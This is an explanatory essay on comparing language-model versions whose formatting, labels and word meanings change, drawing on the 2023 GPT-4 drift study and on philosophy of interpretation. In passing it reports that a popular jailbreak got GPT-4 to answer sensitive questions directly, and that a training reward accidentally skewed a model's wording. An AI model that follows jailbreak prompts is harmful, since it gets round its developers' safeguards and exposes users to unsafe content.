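# Comparing a model's behaviour across versions when its vocabulary and categories change

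## What changes between versions and why scores stop being comparable

Cross-version comparison means giving two versions of an AI model the same test and treating the difference in scores as a change in the model. Companies that sell access to large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to requests) replace them often, and users, regulators and the companies themselves want to know whether the new version refuses more, flatters less or makes fewer mistakes. The scores can show this only if both measure the same thing in the same way. The comparison can fail because the new version formats its answers differently, applies a label to different cases or splits text into different units. It can also fail because the evaluator has changed the test, or because the test was poor from the start.

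The best-known case is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that then ran ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, and the figures are no guide to current systems. The case is still useful because other researchers could rerun the tests, and in the dispute that followed they traced the changed scores to their causes in unusual detail.

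### Correct code in the wrong wrapping

One test used 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically runs submitted programs and checks their output. Chen and colleagues instructed the model to write only code, submitted each reply unedited, and called it "directly executable" if LeetCode accepted it. The share of GPT-4's replies that were directly executable fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

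This drop came mostly from a change in formatting, not a collapse in programming skill. The June version put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it, a common way of marking code for display on a screen, but the judge cannot run code with those marks in it. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March (26 of 50 problems) to 70% in June (35 problems). The judge had accepted only 5 of the June programs as delivered. The fall of 42 percentage points therefore combines a gain of 18 in correctness with a loss of 60 to formatting. On fifty problems, a gain of nine could be luck, but the loss to formatting is far too large to be explained that way.

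Which of the two results is right depends on the construct, the property that an evaluator wants a test to measure. The unedited score is a bad measure of the ability to write correct programs but a fair measure of obedience to instructions about output, on which the June version did do worse. Chen and colleagues defend the second reading, arguing that a developer whose software passes replies straight to an interpreter has a broken product, however good the code inside the wrapping.

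### A test made only of primes

In the first version of the paper, the result that drew the most attention came from asking GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The model was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news reports declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would get full marks and one that always said "no" would get none. They tested 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give away the answer. The March version of GPT-4 also called almost all of these prime, while the June version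 called almost all of them composite. On this evidence, neither version was testing for primality, and the default answer had changed from "prime" to "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor used this case to distinguish capability, what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, what it does under a given prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and costly first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for a model already on sale. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, happens regularly and can change behaviour a great deal. A switched default is what one would expect from fine-tuning. In Scientific American, Kapoor guessed that the newer training data contained fewer primes and more composites, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

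Chen and colleagues then revised the test, keeping 500 primes and adding 500 composites drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when random guessing would score 50%. The June version called almost every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March version got most primes and most composites right, which does not fit their claim that it nearly always guessed "prime".

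The likely explanation is the choice of composites. More than half of the composite numbers in that range are even, and about nineteen in twenty have a factor below 30, so a random draw consists mostly of easy cases, while Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately removed every easy case. A model that tries a few small divisors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on the random draw and fail on the filtered one, so the two sets measured different things even though both were called primality tests. Chen and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since the March version dealt correctly with numbers divisible by 2 or 5 but wrongly reported that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3.

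Part of the drop in accuracy remains after accounting for all this. The prompt told the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). In March GPT-4 did so, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June it mostly wrote only "yes" or "no", and its replies averaged 4 characters. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but did not improve the June version's. Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing in June, but thought this didn't matter because the March version had listed divisors without dividing by them. That seems right for the hard composites, but the written steps evidently helped with the easy ones.

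GPT-3.5's score rose instead, from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. Sometimes it then correctly concluded that the number was prime, but the scorer still counted the opening "No". In June it reasoned first and answered last, so at least some of its improvement reflects a change in the order of its sentences.

Replacing yes-or-no questions with numerical ones does not solve the problem, as a second arithmetic test shows. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits ends at 1). Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in the June version, which answered "one" most of the time. About a third of the intervals did contain exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "one" would have scored nearly as well.

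### Four sources of a changed score

The case contains four different reasons why a score can move, and it helps to keep them apart.

The model's ability or disposition (a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests) may have changed. GPT-4's handling of 100 sensitive questions looks like this kind of change. Chen and colleagues labelled every reply by hand and found that the share of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%. When they put the same questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions, the share fell from 78% to 31%. Formatting did not mislead the human labellers, and the share fell with both kinds of prompt.

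The form of a model's answers may have changed while its ability stayed the same or even improved, as with the backquotes. Refusals also changed in form. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 explained in a paragraph why it would not answer, while the June version wrote a one-line apology. An evaluator who counted refusals by searching for the March wording would have missed many of the June refusals.

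The same label may mean different things in different versions. When the March version of GPT-4 answered "No" to a question about whether a number was prime, it had often found a factor. The June version answered "No" for nearly every number, so that answer was no longer useful evidence that a number was composite.

The fault may also lie in the evaluator's instrument, meaning the questions, the scoring rule and whoever or whatever applies it, as with the all-prime test set. Random variation belongs in this category too. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed about 27% of its answers between March and June. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how much the answers vary when the same version is run twice. Chen and colleagues found that they differed on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, so the change between versions is well outside that range. Kaplan (2026),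 in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of comparison a null test and likens a score published without such checks to a reading from an uncalibrated instrument. He complains that later studies of deployed models still do not state how small a change they could have detected.

Keeping the evaluation method fixed does not guarantee comparable scores, because a constant bias cancels only if it affects both versions equally, and it may not if the new version expresses its answers differently. Kaplan argues that the biases of AI judges, the models that many evaluators now use to grade answers, cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same both times, except where the model's change falls wholly inside the judge's blind spots. The LeetCode result shows another way for the cancelling to fail. The judge rejected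 code with backquotes in both March and June. This did not affect GPT-4's score in March, because its code came without them, but in June backquotes lowered its score by 60 points.

The four sources can also act together, and it is not always clear whether a model's ability has changed or only how it expresses that ability. The June version of GPT-4 may have been worse at arithmetic, or it may just have stopped writing out its steps. Rescoring stripped replies isolates the effect of formatting, and balancing the test set exposes a default answer, but recovering steps that the model never wrote would require finding a prompt that brought them back. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named sensitivity to the prompt as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. The others were construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to,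 and contamination, which is the leaking of test questions into the training data.

### Versions, tokenizers and category schemes

A version is one fixed release or checkpoint (a saved state from training) of a model, with its settings and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before the user's request) stated. Chen and colleagues' 2023 study meets this definition fairly well, since they used dated snapshots, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. A product name alone does not identify a version, because a provider can put a new model behind an old name without notice. TAIRC's newsletter essay *Version Drift* goes further and treats the whole configuration as the object being tested, including tools, document sources and safety filters. It also warns that outsiders can observe a change without being able to tell what caused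 it. This applies to the 2023 study too, because Chen and colleagues could compare outputs but could not see what OpenAI had altered.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Vocabulary" can mean the set of tokens a model can process or the words it tends to use, and the two can change independently.

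A category scheme is a set of defined labels that a model or an evaluator uses to sort requests or answers. One of Kaplan's tests sorts replies by whether the model seeks extra resources, declines them or hedges. Only declining counts as aligned, meaning the behaviour the designers want. If Kaplan had counted hedging as aligned too, any model that hedges would have scored better with the same replies.

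Vocabulary and categories can shift in five places:

- Tokens. In an invented example, the old tokenizer splits "unhelpfulness" into two tokens and the new one into four. If the new one does this to many words, a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer allows the new version much less text, and some answers break off before the conclusion.
- Output labels. Chen and colleagues' opinion survey offered "Refused" as one of the lettered options. In one example the June version of GPT-4 ignored the letters and wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. A scoring program that recognised only letters would have had nowhere to put that reply.
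- Policy definitions. In another invented example, a company moves questions about painkiller doses from "medical advice" to "general health information". The refusal rate for medical advice changes although the model answers every question as before.
- Ordinary wording. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* relates, because a reward signal in training had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* records a further rise with GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before the company found the cause. A program that used such words to detect fantasy writing would have found more fantasy. Odd words can turn up in reasoning traces as well, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
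- Internal features, the patterns of activity inside a model that researchers associate with a trait or a concept. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the harmful share grew, internal readings of the model's traits moved steadily, while its answers barely changed until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the answers moved as well. An evaluator who tracked only the features and one who tracked only the usual answers would have reported different histories of the same model.

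### The order of work

The order in which an evaluator deals with these problems matters because early mistakes carry into later steps. The evaluator first has to decide what would count as the new version meaning the same thing by "refuse" or "harmful" as the old one, since every later check depends on that standard. The next step is to account for any differences in how the two versions split text into units, which would distort comparisons of answer lengths or word probabilities. The evaluator then converts results from the old categories into the new ones, and only after that tests whether each question still measures the same construct in both versions, because a relabelled answer can make a sound question look faulty.

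When the new version uses words in new ways, the evaluator has to interpret them from its behaviour. This takes more judgement than the earlier steps, and it helps to have done those first. If the evaluator has access to the model's internals, inspecting them can then support or undermine the interpretation. The evaluator decides last whether to continue the old series of scores or start a new one, because that depends on how much of the difference the other steps have explained.

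## Inferring what a version means from its behaviour

An evaluator might ask two versions of a model whether "You sing like a rusty gate", a stranger's comment on an amateur singer's video, is harmful. The old version answers yes, but the new version answers no, and does the same for dozens of other mild insults, so the share of comments labelled harmful falls. The meaning of "harmful" may have changed, so that the new version applies it only to things worse than hurt feelings. Or the word may mean the same as before, and the model's judgment of insults may have changed, so that it now treats mild ones as harmless.

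Since 1960, philosophers of language have worked on a harder form of this problem, which is how to find out what a speaker means and believes when the interpreter starts with no knowledge of either. They developed their methods for human speakers, but an evaluator can apply them to AI versions by treating the old version's language as the interpreter's own and the new version's as foreign. This choice is only a convenience, since the old version's words are no clearer in themselves, but the evaluator has usually seen months of its replies and knows roughly where it applies each label.

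The new version's words still need translating, even though it writes fluent English. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that two friends can assume they mean much the same by a word because they have had similar experiences with the thing it names, but that nobody can yet assume this about ChatGPT.

### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". She writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and again when there is only an owl. The speaker assents the first time and dissents the second. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine allowed her only this kind of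 evidence because he thought meaning included nothing beyond what an observer could gather from behaviour.

She is collecting the sentence's stimulus meaning, the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. Quine meant stimulation of the senses, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than the objects that cause it, such as rabbits. The notion suits a text model rather well because all the model's input is text, which the evaluator controls completely and can repeat exactly in a fresh session. The stimulus meaning of "That is harmful" for a given version is roughly the set of prompts that would get a yes together with the set that would get a no, and a labelled test set is a sample of it. In the invented case, the sample shows that the stimulus meaning has changed between versions, but not why.

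Quine's translator starts with observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which nearly all speakers agree when they are in the same situation. "That is harmful" is not an observation sentence, because competent English speakers disagree about it whenever they disagree about how easily singers are hurt. An evaluator following Quine would therefore begin with plainer sentences, such as "That comment is about her voice" or "That is an insult". If the two versions classify different comments as insults, it is too early to test them on harm.

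Even complete agreement leaves some room for doubt. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a second translator could write "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", and every assent would support both translations. Pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the translator has correctly translated "is the same as". If the native phrase really means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the second translation too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a rival translator can always adjust some other entry in the dictionary. An evaluator has a smaller version of this problem when the new model defines "harmful" as "likely to cause real injury", because the evaluator still has to find out what the model counts as real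 injury.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that translators would have trouble finding it. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every theory, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation remains undetermined even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature. His answer depends on the assumption that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about observable behaviour, which many philosophers reject.

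An evaluator does not need to settle the matter, because the rabbit case is unusual in that whole rabbits and their attached parts always appear together. The two readings of "harmful" give different answers on some cases, and the evaluator's job is to find those cases. Rane and colleagues mention a similar example, an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. On photographs of wolves in snow, "wolf" and "snow" fit the classifier's behaviour equally well, but a photograph of a wolf on a beach would distinguish them.

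### Belief or meaning

Donald Davidson, Quine's best-known student, changed the task in a 1973 article called "Radical Interpretation". His interpreter does not pair foreign sentences with her own. She builds a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the language, working up from a finite list of axioms about its words. A typical result looks like this:

"Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining.

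Such statements can be true and still fail as interpretations. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is true because both halves are true, but it gives the wrong meaning for "Snow is white". The interpreter rules it out by checking many sentences on many occasions and finding that the speaker uses the word "snow" around snow and not around grass.

"Comment C is harmful" has two candidate meanings in the new version's language. It may be true if and only if C would hurt someone, even slightly, or if and only if C would hurt someone seriously.

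Davidson's evidence is the sentences that a speaker holds true on particular occasions. She holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. We could work out her meanings from her beliefs, or the reverse, but at the start we know neither. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory has to interpret a speaker's words and specify some of her beliefs at the same time. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this interdependence as a circle that he broke by holding one of the two factors steady.

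Davidson held belief constant, using the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like her own. If it is raining and the speaker says "Es regnet", the interpreter credits him with the belief that it is raining and infers the sentence's meaning from that belief. Quine had used a similar rule, reasoning that a translation full of silly remarks is probably the translator's fault. Davidson's version aims to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes requires attributing a false belief to him.

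In Davidson's own example, which is close to the insult case, someone keeps calling emeralds "blue". We can say that by "blue" she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that either interpretation would work as long as the interpreter used it consistently, and that no fact favoured one over the other. He compared the choice to that between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

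When the "harmful" rate falls between versions, an evaluator can attribute the fall to a new meaning of the word or to a new attitude in the model. Without evidence to tell these apart, the evaluator should use the same interpretation throughout a series of scores. Attributing one fall to a new meaning and the next to a new attitude is like mixing two temperature scales on one chart.

But this seems too permissive in the case of the emeralds. Suppose the speaker also calls grass and limes "blue". If we take her "blue" to mean green, we attribute one unusual word to her, rather than a false belief about nearly every plant she has seen, so this reading is plainly more charitable. If emeralds are the only green things she calls "blue", and she has never seen one, a false belief about their colour is the better explanation. Davidson may be right that some ties between readings would survive all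 possible evidence, but most of the ties an evaluator meets arise because the evaluator hasn't asked enough questions.

Charity also applies only to real assertions. An interpreter who took the June 2023 GPT-4's default answer of "composite" as a sincere judgement each time would have to conclude that it had many false beliefs about primes or meant something unusual by the word. So the first check in the insult case is whether the new version's label varies with the comment at all. The test set should therefore include both death threats and birthday wishes.

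The dependence of meaning on belief is also a problem for Rane and colleagues' proposal that people and AI systems must come to share concepts before anyone tries to align their values. In one of their examples, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one, and says that the tall glass has more. Rane and colleagues think the child lacks the concept of volume. But one could also say that the child has a false belief about what happens to juice in tall glasses, or that by "more" the child means "higher up". If Davidson is right, nobody can work out all of a speaker's concepts before considering the speaker's beliefs, and an evaluator who wants to report a change in a model's values must also defend a claim about what its words mean.

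### Four probes for the insult case

The questions below are ones a philosopher or dictionary-maker might ask a person who uses words in a puzzling way, and the answers are invented. Each question should go to both versions more than once, in fresh sessions under the same system prompt, because a version can give conflicting answers in different runs.

The evaluator can ask each version to define "harmful". If the old one answers "likely to hurt or upset someone" and the new one "likely to cause serious or lasting damage", that suggests the meaning has changed. This is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible definition that it doesn't use when labelling comments. To test the definition, the evaluator can have a person or another model label the same comments with it and check whether they reproduce the version's labels. If they can't, the definition doesn't describe how the version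 uses the word.

The evaluator can test *entailments* by asking, for example, whether "The comment upset her for an hour" implies "The comment harmed her". If the old version answers yes and the new one answers no, the meaning of "harmed" seems to have changed. If both answer yes, and the new version adds that nobody would be upset by a remark about a rusty gate, then "harmed" means the same in both versions and they disagree about how singers react. This test gets closer to the disagreement than asking for a definition does, because the model has to use the word. But it assumes that "upset" has kept its meaning, which is the same problem the translator has with "is the same as". The evaluator can only check "upset" in the same way, and stop once the remaining doubts are too far-fetched to matter.

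*Contrast cases* are sets of examples that differ in one respect. The most useful ones here involve slight harms unrelated to insults, such as a paper cut, a stubbed toe, or the theft of a small coin. If the new version no longer labels any of these harmful, it has raised its threshold for the word in general. But if it still labels the paper cut harmful and has changed its answer only on insults, it is much more likely to have a new view of insults. Severe insults also belong in the set. If the new version labels even those harmless, the threshold explanation becomes less plausible, because the worst insults should still exceed a raised threshold.

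*Changed facts.* The evaluator adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the singer read the comment, cried, and took the video down. If the new version now answers "harmful", its earlier answer probably depended on a guess about how she would react, and "harmful" means about the same as it did in the old version. If the new version accepts that she cried and still answers "not harmful", the two versions' disagreement wasn't about the facts of the case.

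That last result is hard to interpret, and more probing may not help. If the new version answers that crying over a comment isn't harm, the answer could be about what the word "harm" means, or it could express a moral opinion that hurt feelings don't count for much. People have the same trouble understanding each other's use of "cruel" and "unfair", because these words describe and evaluate at once, which makes meaning hard to separate from belief. An evaluator who can't separate them should report only the pattern of answers.

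Some versions will show no steady pattern. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a model lacks a stable belief about an issue if its verdict depends on how the prompt is worded, and likens this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. If the new version calls the rusty-gate comment harmless when the prompt is worded one way and harmful when it is worded another, "the model changed its view" may be wrong because the model now has no settled view.

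### Evidence from actions, training and internals

All four probes involve asking the model questions. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech and too little on what people do. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his entire history, and has to "solve for the rest", which is what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts fix the mental ones, and by what rules, and wasn't proposing a practical method.

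Lewis's rules are six constraints on any acceptable interpretation. Karl's beliefs and desires should be ones that he ought to have (charity), and should give him good reasons for what he does (rationalization). He and the people he talks to should be trying to speak the truth in their language (truthfulness). The meanings of his sentences should come from a finite and fairly simple set of rules (generativity). His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say (manifestation), and they should be the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours (the triangle principle). Lewis favoured working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything he does, and only then working out what his words mean.

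An evaluator can use rationalization to test the new version without asking it for labels, by requesting a mildly insulting comment to post under a video of a stranger singing. If the new version calls such comments harmless but refuses to write one, and gives the singer's feelings as its reason, then it still gives those feelings weight, and its "harmless" looks like a change of wording. If it readily writes the comment where the old version declined, a change of view is the better explanation. The stated reason matters because a model may also refuse out of politeness or because of a site's rules.

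Lewis's version of charity is also more useful here than Davidson's, because it allows for a speaker's past. We should attribute to a speaker the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. A model's training can help settle whether the word or the view has changed. Suppose the developer told the people who rated the new version's answers to mark a comment as harmful only if it could cause lasting damage. That instruction is about how to use the word "harmful". If the new training data instead contained thousands of threads in which people laughed off insults, those threads are evidence about insults, and a model that learned from them has changed its view. Developers have records of this training, but outsiders rarely see them.

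Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain when no interpretation satisfied every constraint perfectly and several struck different compromises. He refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and wrote that a proof of this would only show him that some constraint was missing. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it. Still, when two interpretations fit a model's behaviour equally well, it is sensible for an evaluator to look for further evidence before concluding that no fact could decide between them.

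Chalmers applies Lewis's programme to AI through computational interpretation, which starts from a neural network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. He distinguishes this from Davidson's behavioural interpretation and Lewis's physical interpretation. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter was a fiction because nobody has that much information about a human brain, but Chalmers points out that people can have nearly all of the computational facts about an AI system. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of what a system judges and aims at, with degrees of confidence. An ideal log for the insult case might show that both versions expected the comment to upset the singer but only one judged it harmful.

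Nobody can produce such a log yet. Chalmers draws on two ideas about what an internal state represents, one based on what normally causes the state and the other on what the state causes. He thinks neither gives a complete theory alone, and he finds gaps in every current technique. Reasoning traces come closest in form to a log, but they leave things out and sometimes misstate why a model gave its answer. Comparing internal features between versions has its own difficulties and requires access to the model's internals. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies is in roughly the same position as Davidson's interpreter.

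### Reassigning reference

The permutation argument is a problem for all of this evidence. According to the argument, we could change what every word in a language refers to without changing whether any sentence is true. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, and no evidence about which sentences speakers hold true can reveal the change.

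Any permutation p, a rule that gives each thing a partner so that everything is a partner exactly once, can be used to reinterpret names and predicates without changing which sentences are true. A name that used to refer to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate that used to apply to the things in a set S now applies to their partners. If "harmful" used to apply to the things in S, then "x is harmful" is now true just when p(x) is the partner of something in S. Since no two things share a partner, that happens just when x is in S, which is when the sentence was true before. Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "every" keep their truth values too.

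Suppose the old version judges three comments, the insult, a threat and a compliment, and calls only the first two harmful. We can reinterpret its words so that "the insult" refers to the threat, "the threat" to the compliment and "the compliment" to the insult, while "harmful" applies to the threat and the compliment. "The insult is harmful" is still true, because it is now about the threat. "The threat is harmful" is also still true, and "The compliment is harmful" is still false.

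The argument works, but it has little bearing on the evaluator's question. A permutation preserves verdicts, and the trouble in the insult case began when a verdict changed, so the argument cannot explain the new version's answers or give a reason to prefer either explanation of them. It does cast doubt on the assumption that two versions with identical verdicts must be referring to the same things.

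Hilary Putnam used this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that our words have any determinate connection to the world. A natural objection is that causal links tie the word "threat" to threats. Putnam replied that a theory of causal links is just more theory, whose words can be reinterpreted like any others. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objected that this reply confuses two requirements. If causal links constrain reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the links themselves, and finding a reading on which the sentence "causal links constrain reference" is true isn't enough.

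Lewis preferred a constraint on the things referred to. Some classes of things are more natural than others, in that their members really are alike. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things. The "grue" things, a philosopher's invention, form a far less natural class, made up of green things up to some date and blue things after it. The best interpretation balances making what we say true against giving our words natural referents. Most permuted schemes give words very unnatural referents.

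Lewis's reply rules out the wilder reassignments, such as a "harmful" that applies to threats and compliments, but not every alternative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia article, Lewis's view favours rabbits over undetached rabbit-parts, but Lewis says in a footnote that rabbit-parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. "Causes some hurt" and "causes serious hurt" are probably just as close in eligibility, since neither marks a deep division in nature. Lewis's reply therefore solves a problem that nobody had in practice, and the evaluator still has to use probes to choose between the two readings.

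Another, more practical reply doesn't depend on natural classes. Many evaluations require only that the new version use a word for the same things as the old one. If a website hides the comments a model labels harmful, the new version needs to pick out the same comments, whatever the word ultimately refers to. Quine himself never denied that people translate successfully for practical purposes. But stable use isn't enough to support a claim about the model's attitudes. A count can show that the new version hides fewer insults, but concluding that it cares less about people's feelings requires interpretation.

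### Whether versions mean anything

So far we have assumed that a model's words mean something and that it has views, or something like them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rejected the first assumption for systems trained only on text. They argued that meaning is the relation between words and what speakers are trying to communicate about the world, and that a system exposed only to words cannot learn this relation. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It does well at small talk, but when one of the people faces a bear and asks for help, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never connected words with things.

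The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the other side in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from externalism, the view that the meaning of words depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as a word's history and the community that uses it. For example, most people who say "elm" could not identify one, but they still refer to elms. They argue that if human meaning works this way, a generalized version of the theory can apply to AI systems, even if what happens inside those systems does not resemble human thought.

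Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that language models inherit meanings from the language they use. He also looks for a way around the dispute by proposing "generalized" attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Evaluators could then describe a model's goals and its picture of the world without deciding whether it literally believes anything. Such descriptions claim less, because an attitude that even a thermostat can have tells us little about whether a model minds if the singer cries.

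The dispute affects how an evaluator describes the results of a version comparison more than it affects the data. If Bender and Koller are right, and their argument extends to current models, the new version has neither meanings nor views, so the question of whether the word's meaning or the model's view has changed has no answer. The scores are still useful, because people read the replies and understand "harmful" in its ordinary English sense. The evaluator can report that the new version gives these readers fewer warnings about insults, and can use the four probes to predict what they will see.

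On an externalist view, if "harmful" in a model's reply gets its meaning from the community of English speakers, it means the same in both versions, and the new version has made a different judgement, which may be right or wrong. But if the developer has defined the term in a written policy, its meaning plausibly comes from that policy, and the evaluator should check whether anyone has edited it.

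On a third view, a word's meaning depends on the inferences a speaker makes with it. Chalmers cites Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill as applying such a view to language models. If they are right, retraining can change what a model means by a word, and the entailment probe is the most direct test of whether it has.

An evaluator who doesn't want to take sides can describe the result in words that every side would accept. For example, the evaluator could report that the new version stopped applying "harmful" to mild insults, still applied it to paper cuts, and applied it to the rusty-gate comment again when told in the prompt that the singer had cried.

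## Deciding whether a changed category still refers to the same thing

Sometimes a word is openly redefined, through a vote or a rewritten policy, so nobody has to infer the change from behaviour. Even then, it can be unclear whether the old and new results are about the same thing. In August 2006, when the usual list of planets had nine names, the International Astronomical Union published a draft definition that would have raised the number to twelve. Eight days later, at a meeting in Prague, its members passed a different definition that reduced the number to eight, although the objects themselves had not changed.

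Under the definition they passed, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto has not cleared its neighbourhood, so it became a "dwarf planet", along with Ceres, the largest asteroid, and a distant body temporarily named 2003 UB313. Members voted down a resolution that would have kept dwarf planets as a kind of planet, so dwarf planets do not count as planets despite their name.

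When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, the number of planets fell by 11%, but the Solar System did not change. If a developer redefines "harmful" and the share of harmful replies falls by 11%, an evaluator could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the model's behaviour, and that mistake is much harder to spot. Philosophers have proposed several standards for when a redefined word still refers to the same thing, and they disagree about cases like these.

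### Reference and the world

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that people on Earth were still referring to H2O and people on Twin Earth were not, because each group used "water" for whatever was the same stuff as the liquid around them. Chemists later changed what people believed about water without changing what the word referred to.

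Putnam's externalism also has a social part, which explains how people who could not identify an elm still refer to elms by relying on others who can. Kitcher (1982) admits in *Genes* that he couldn't tell a weasel from a stoat, but he can talk about weasels for the same reason.

If Putnam is right, a definition can change completely and still describe the same thing. Kitcher points out that people first used "acid" for certain sample substances and that chemists later defined acids as compounds that can supply hydrogen ions, a better description of the same substances.

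"Planet" fits this picture less well. Nearly round bodies and bodies that have cleared their orbits are both real groups, and astronomers voted on which to call planets. "Harmful" and "refusal" fit even less well, since nobody supposes that harmful comments share a hidden composition. The social part still applies, because raters and users may rely on a developer's policy team to decide what counts as harmful. But a policy team that changes its definition of "harmful" may have started talking about something else, whereas a chemist who defines "acid" badly is still talking about acids and is wrong about them.

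### Words with more than one referent

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another. His example, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, was "mass" as Newton's followers used it. They believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass stays the same at any speed. According to relativity, no quantity does both. Relativistic mass times velocity gives the momentum, but relativistic mass grows with speed, reaching 1.25 times the rest mass at 60% of the speed of light. Rest mass stays the same, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum.

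Field thought that no fact about Newton's followers could settle which of these quantities they meant, and that their word partially denoted both. On his account, a Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "A loaded cart has more mass than an empty one" is true on both readings. So is most of what people had reason to say about mass before anyone studied very fast objects.

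"Refusal" could easily be a word of this kind. Suppose that whenever the old version of a model declined a request in words, it also withheld what the user wanted, and that this happened in 20% of replies. The new version sometimes apologises and then helps anyway, and sometimes changes the subject without declining. If it declines in words in 15% of replies and withholds help in 12%, refusals have fallen on both readings, and an evaluator can report a fall without choosing between them. If it declines in 15% and withholds help in 24%, the claim that refusals fell is neither true nor false on Field's account, and the evaluator should report the two figures separately. (All of these numbers are invented.)

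Kitcher had made a related proposal in 1978, about the chemist Joseph Priestley. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Priestley made a gas in which candles burned unusually well and called it "dephlogisticated air", believing it was air without phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist. On Kitcher's account, the phrase's referent varied between uses. Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas he had made and breathed, and to nothing when he meant air with its phlogiston removed.

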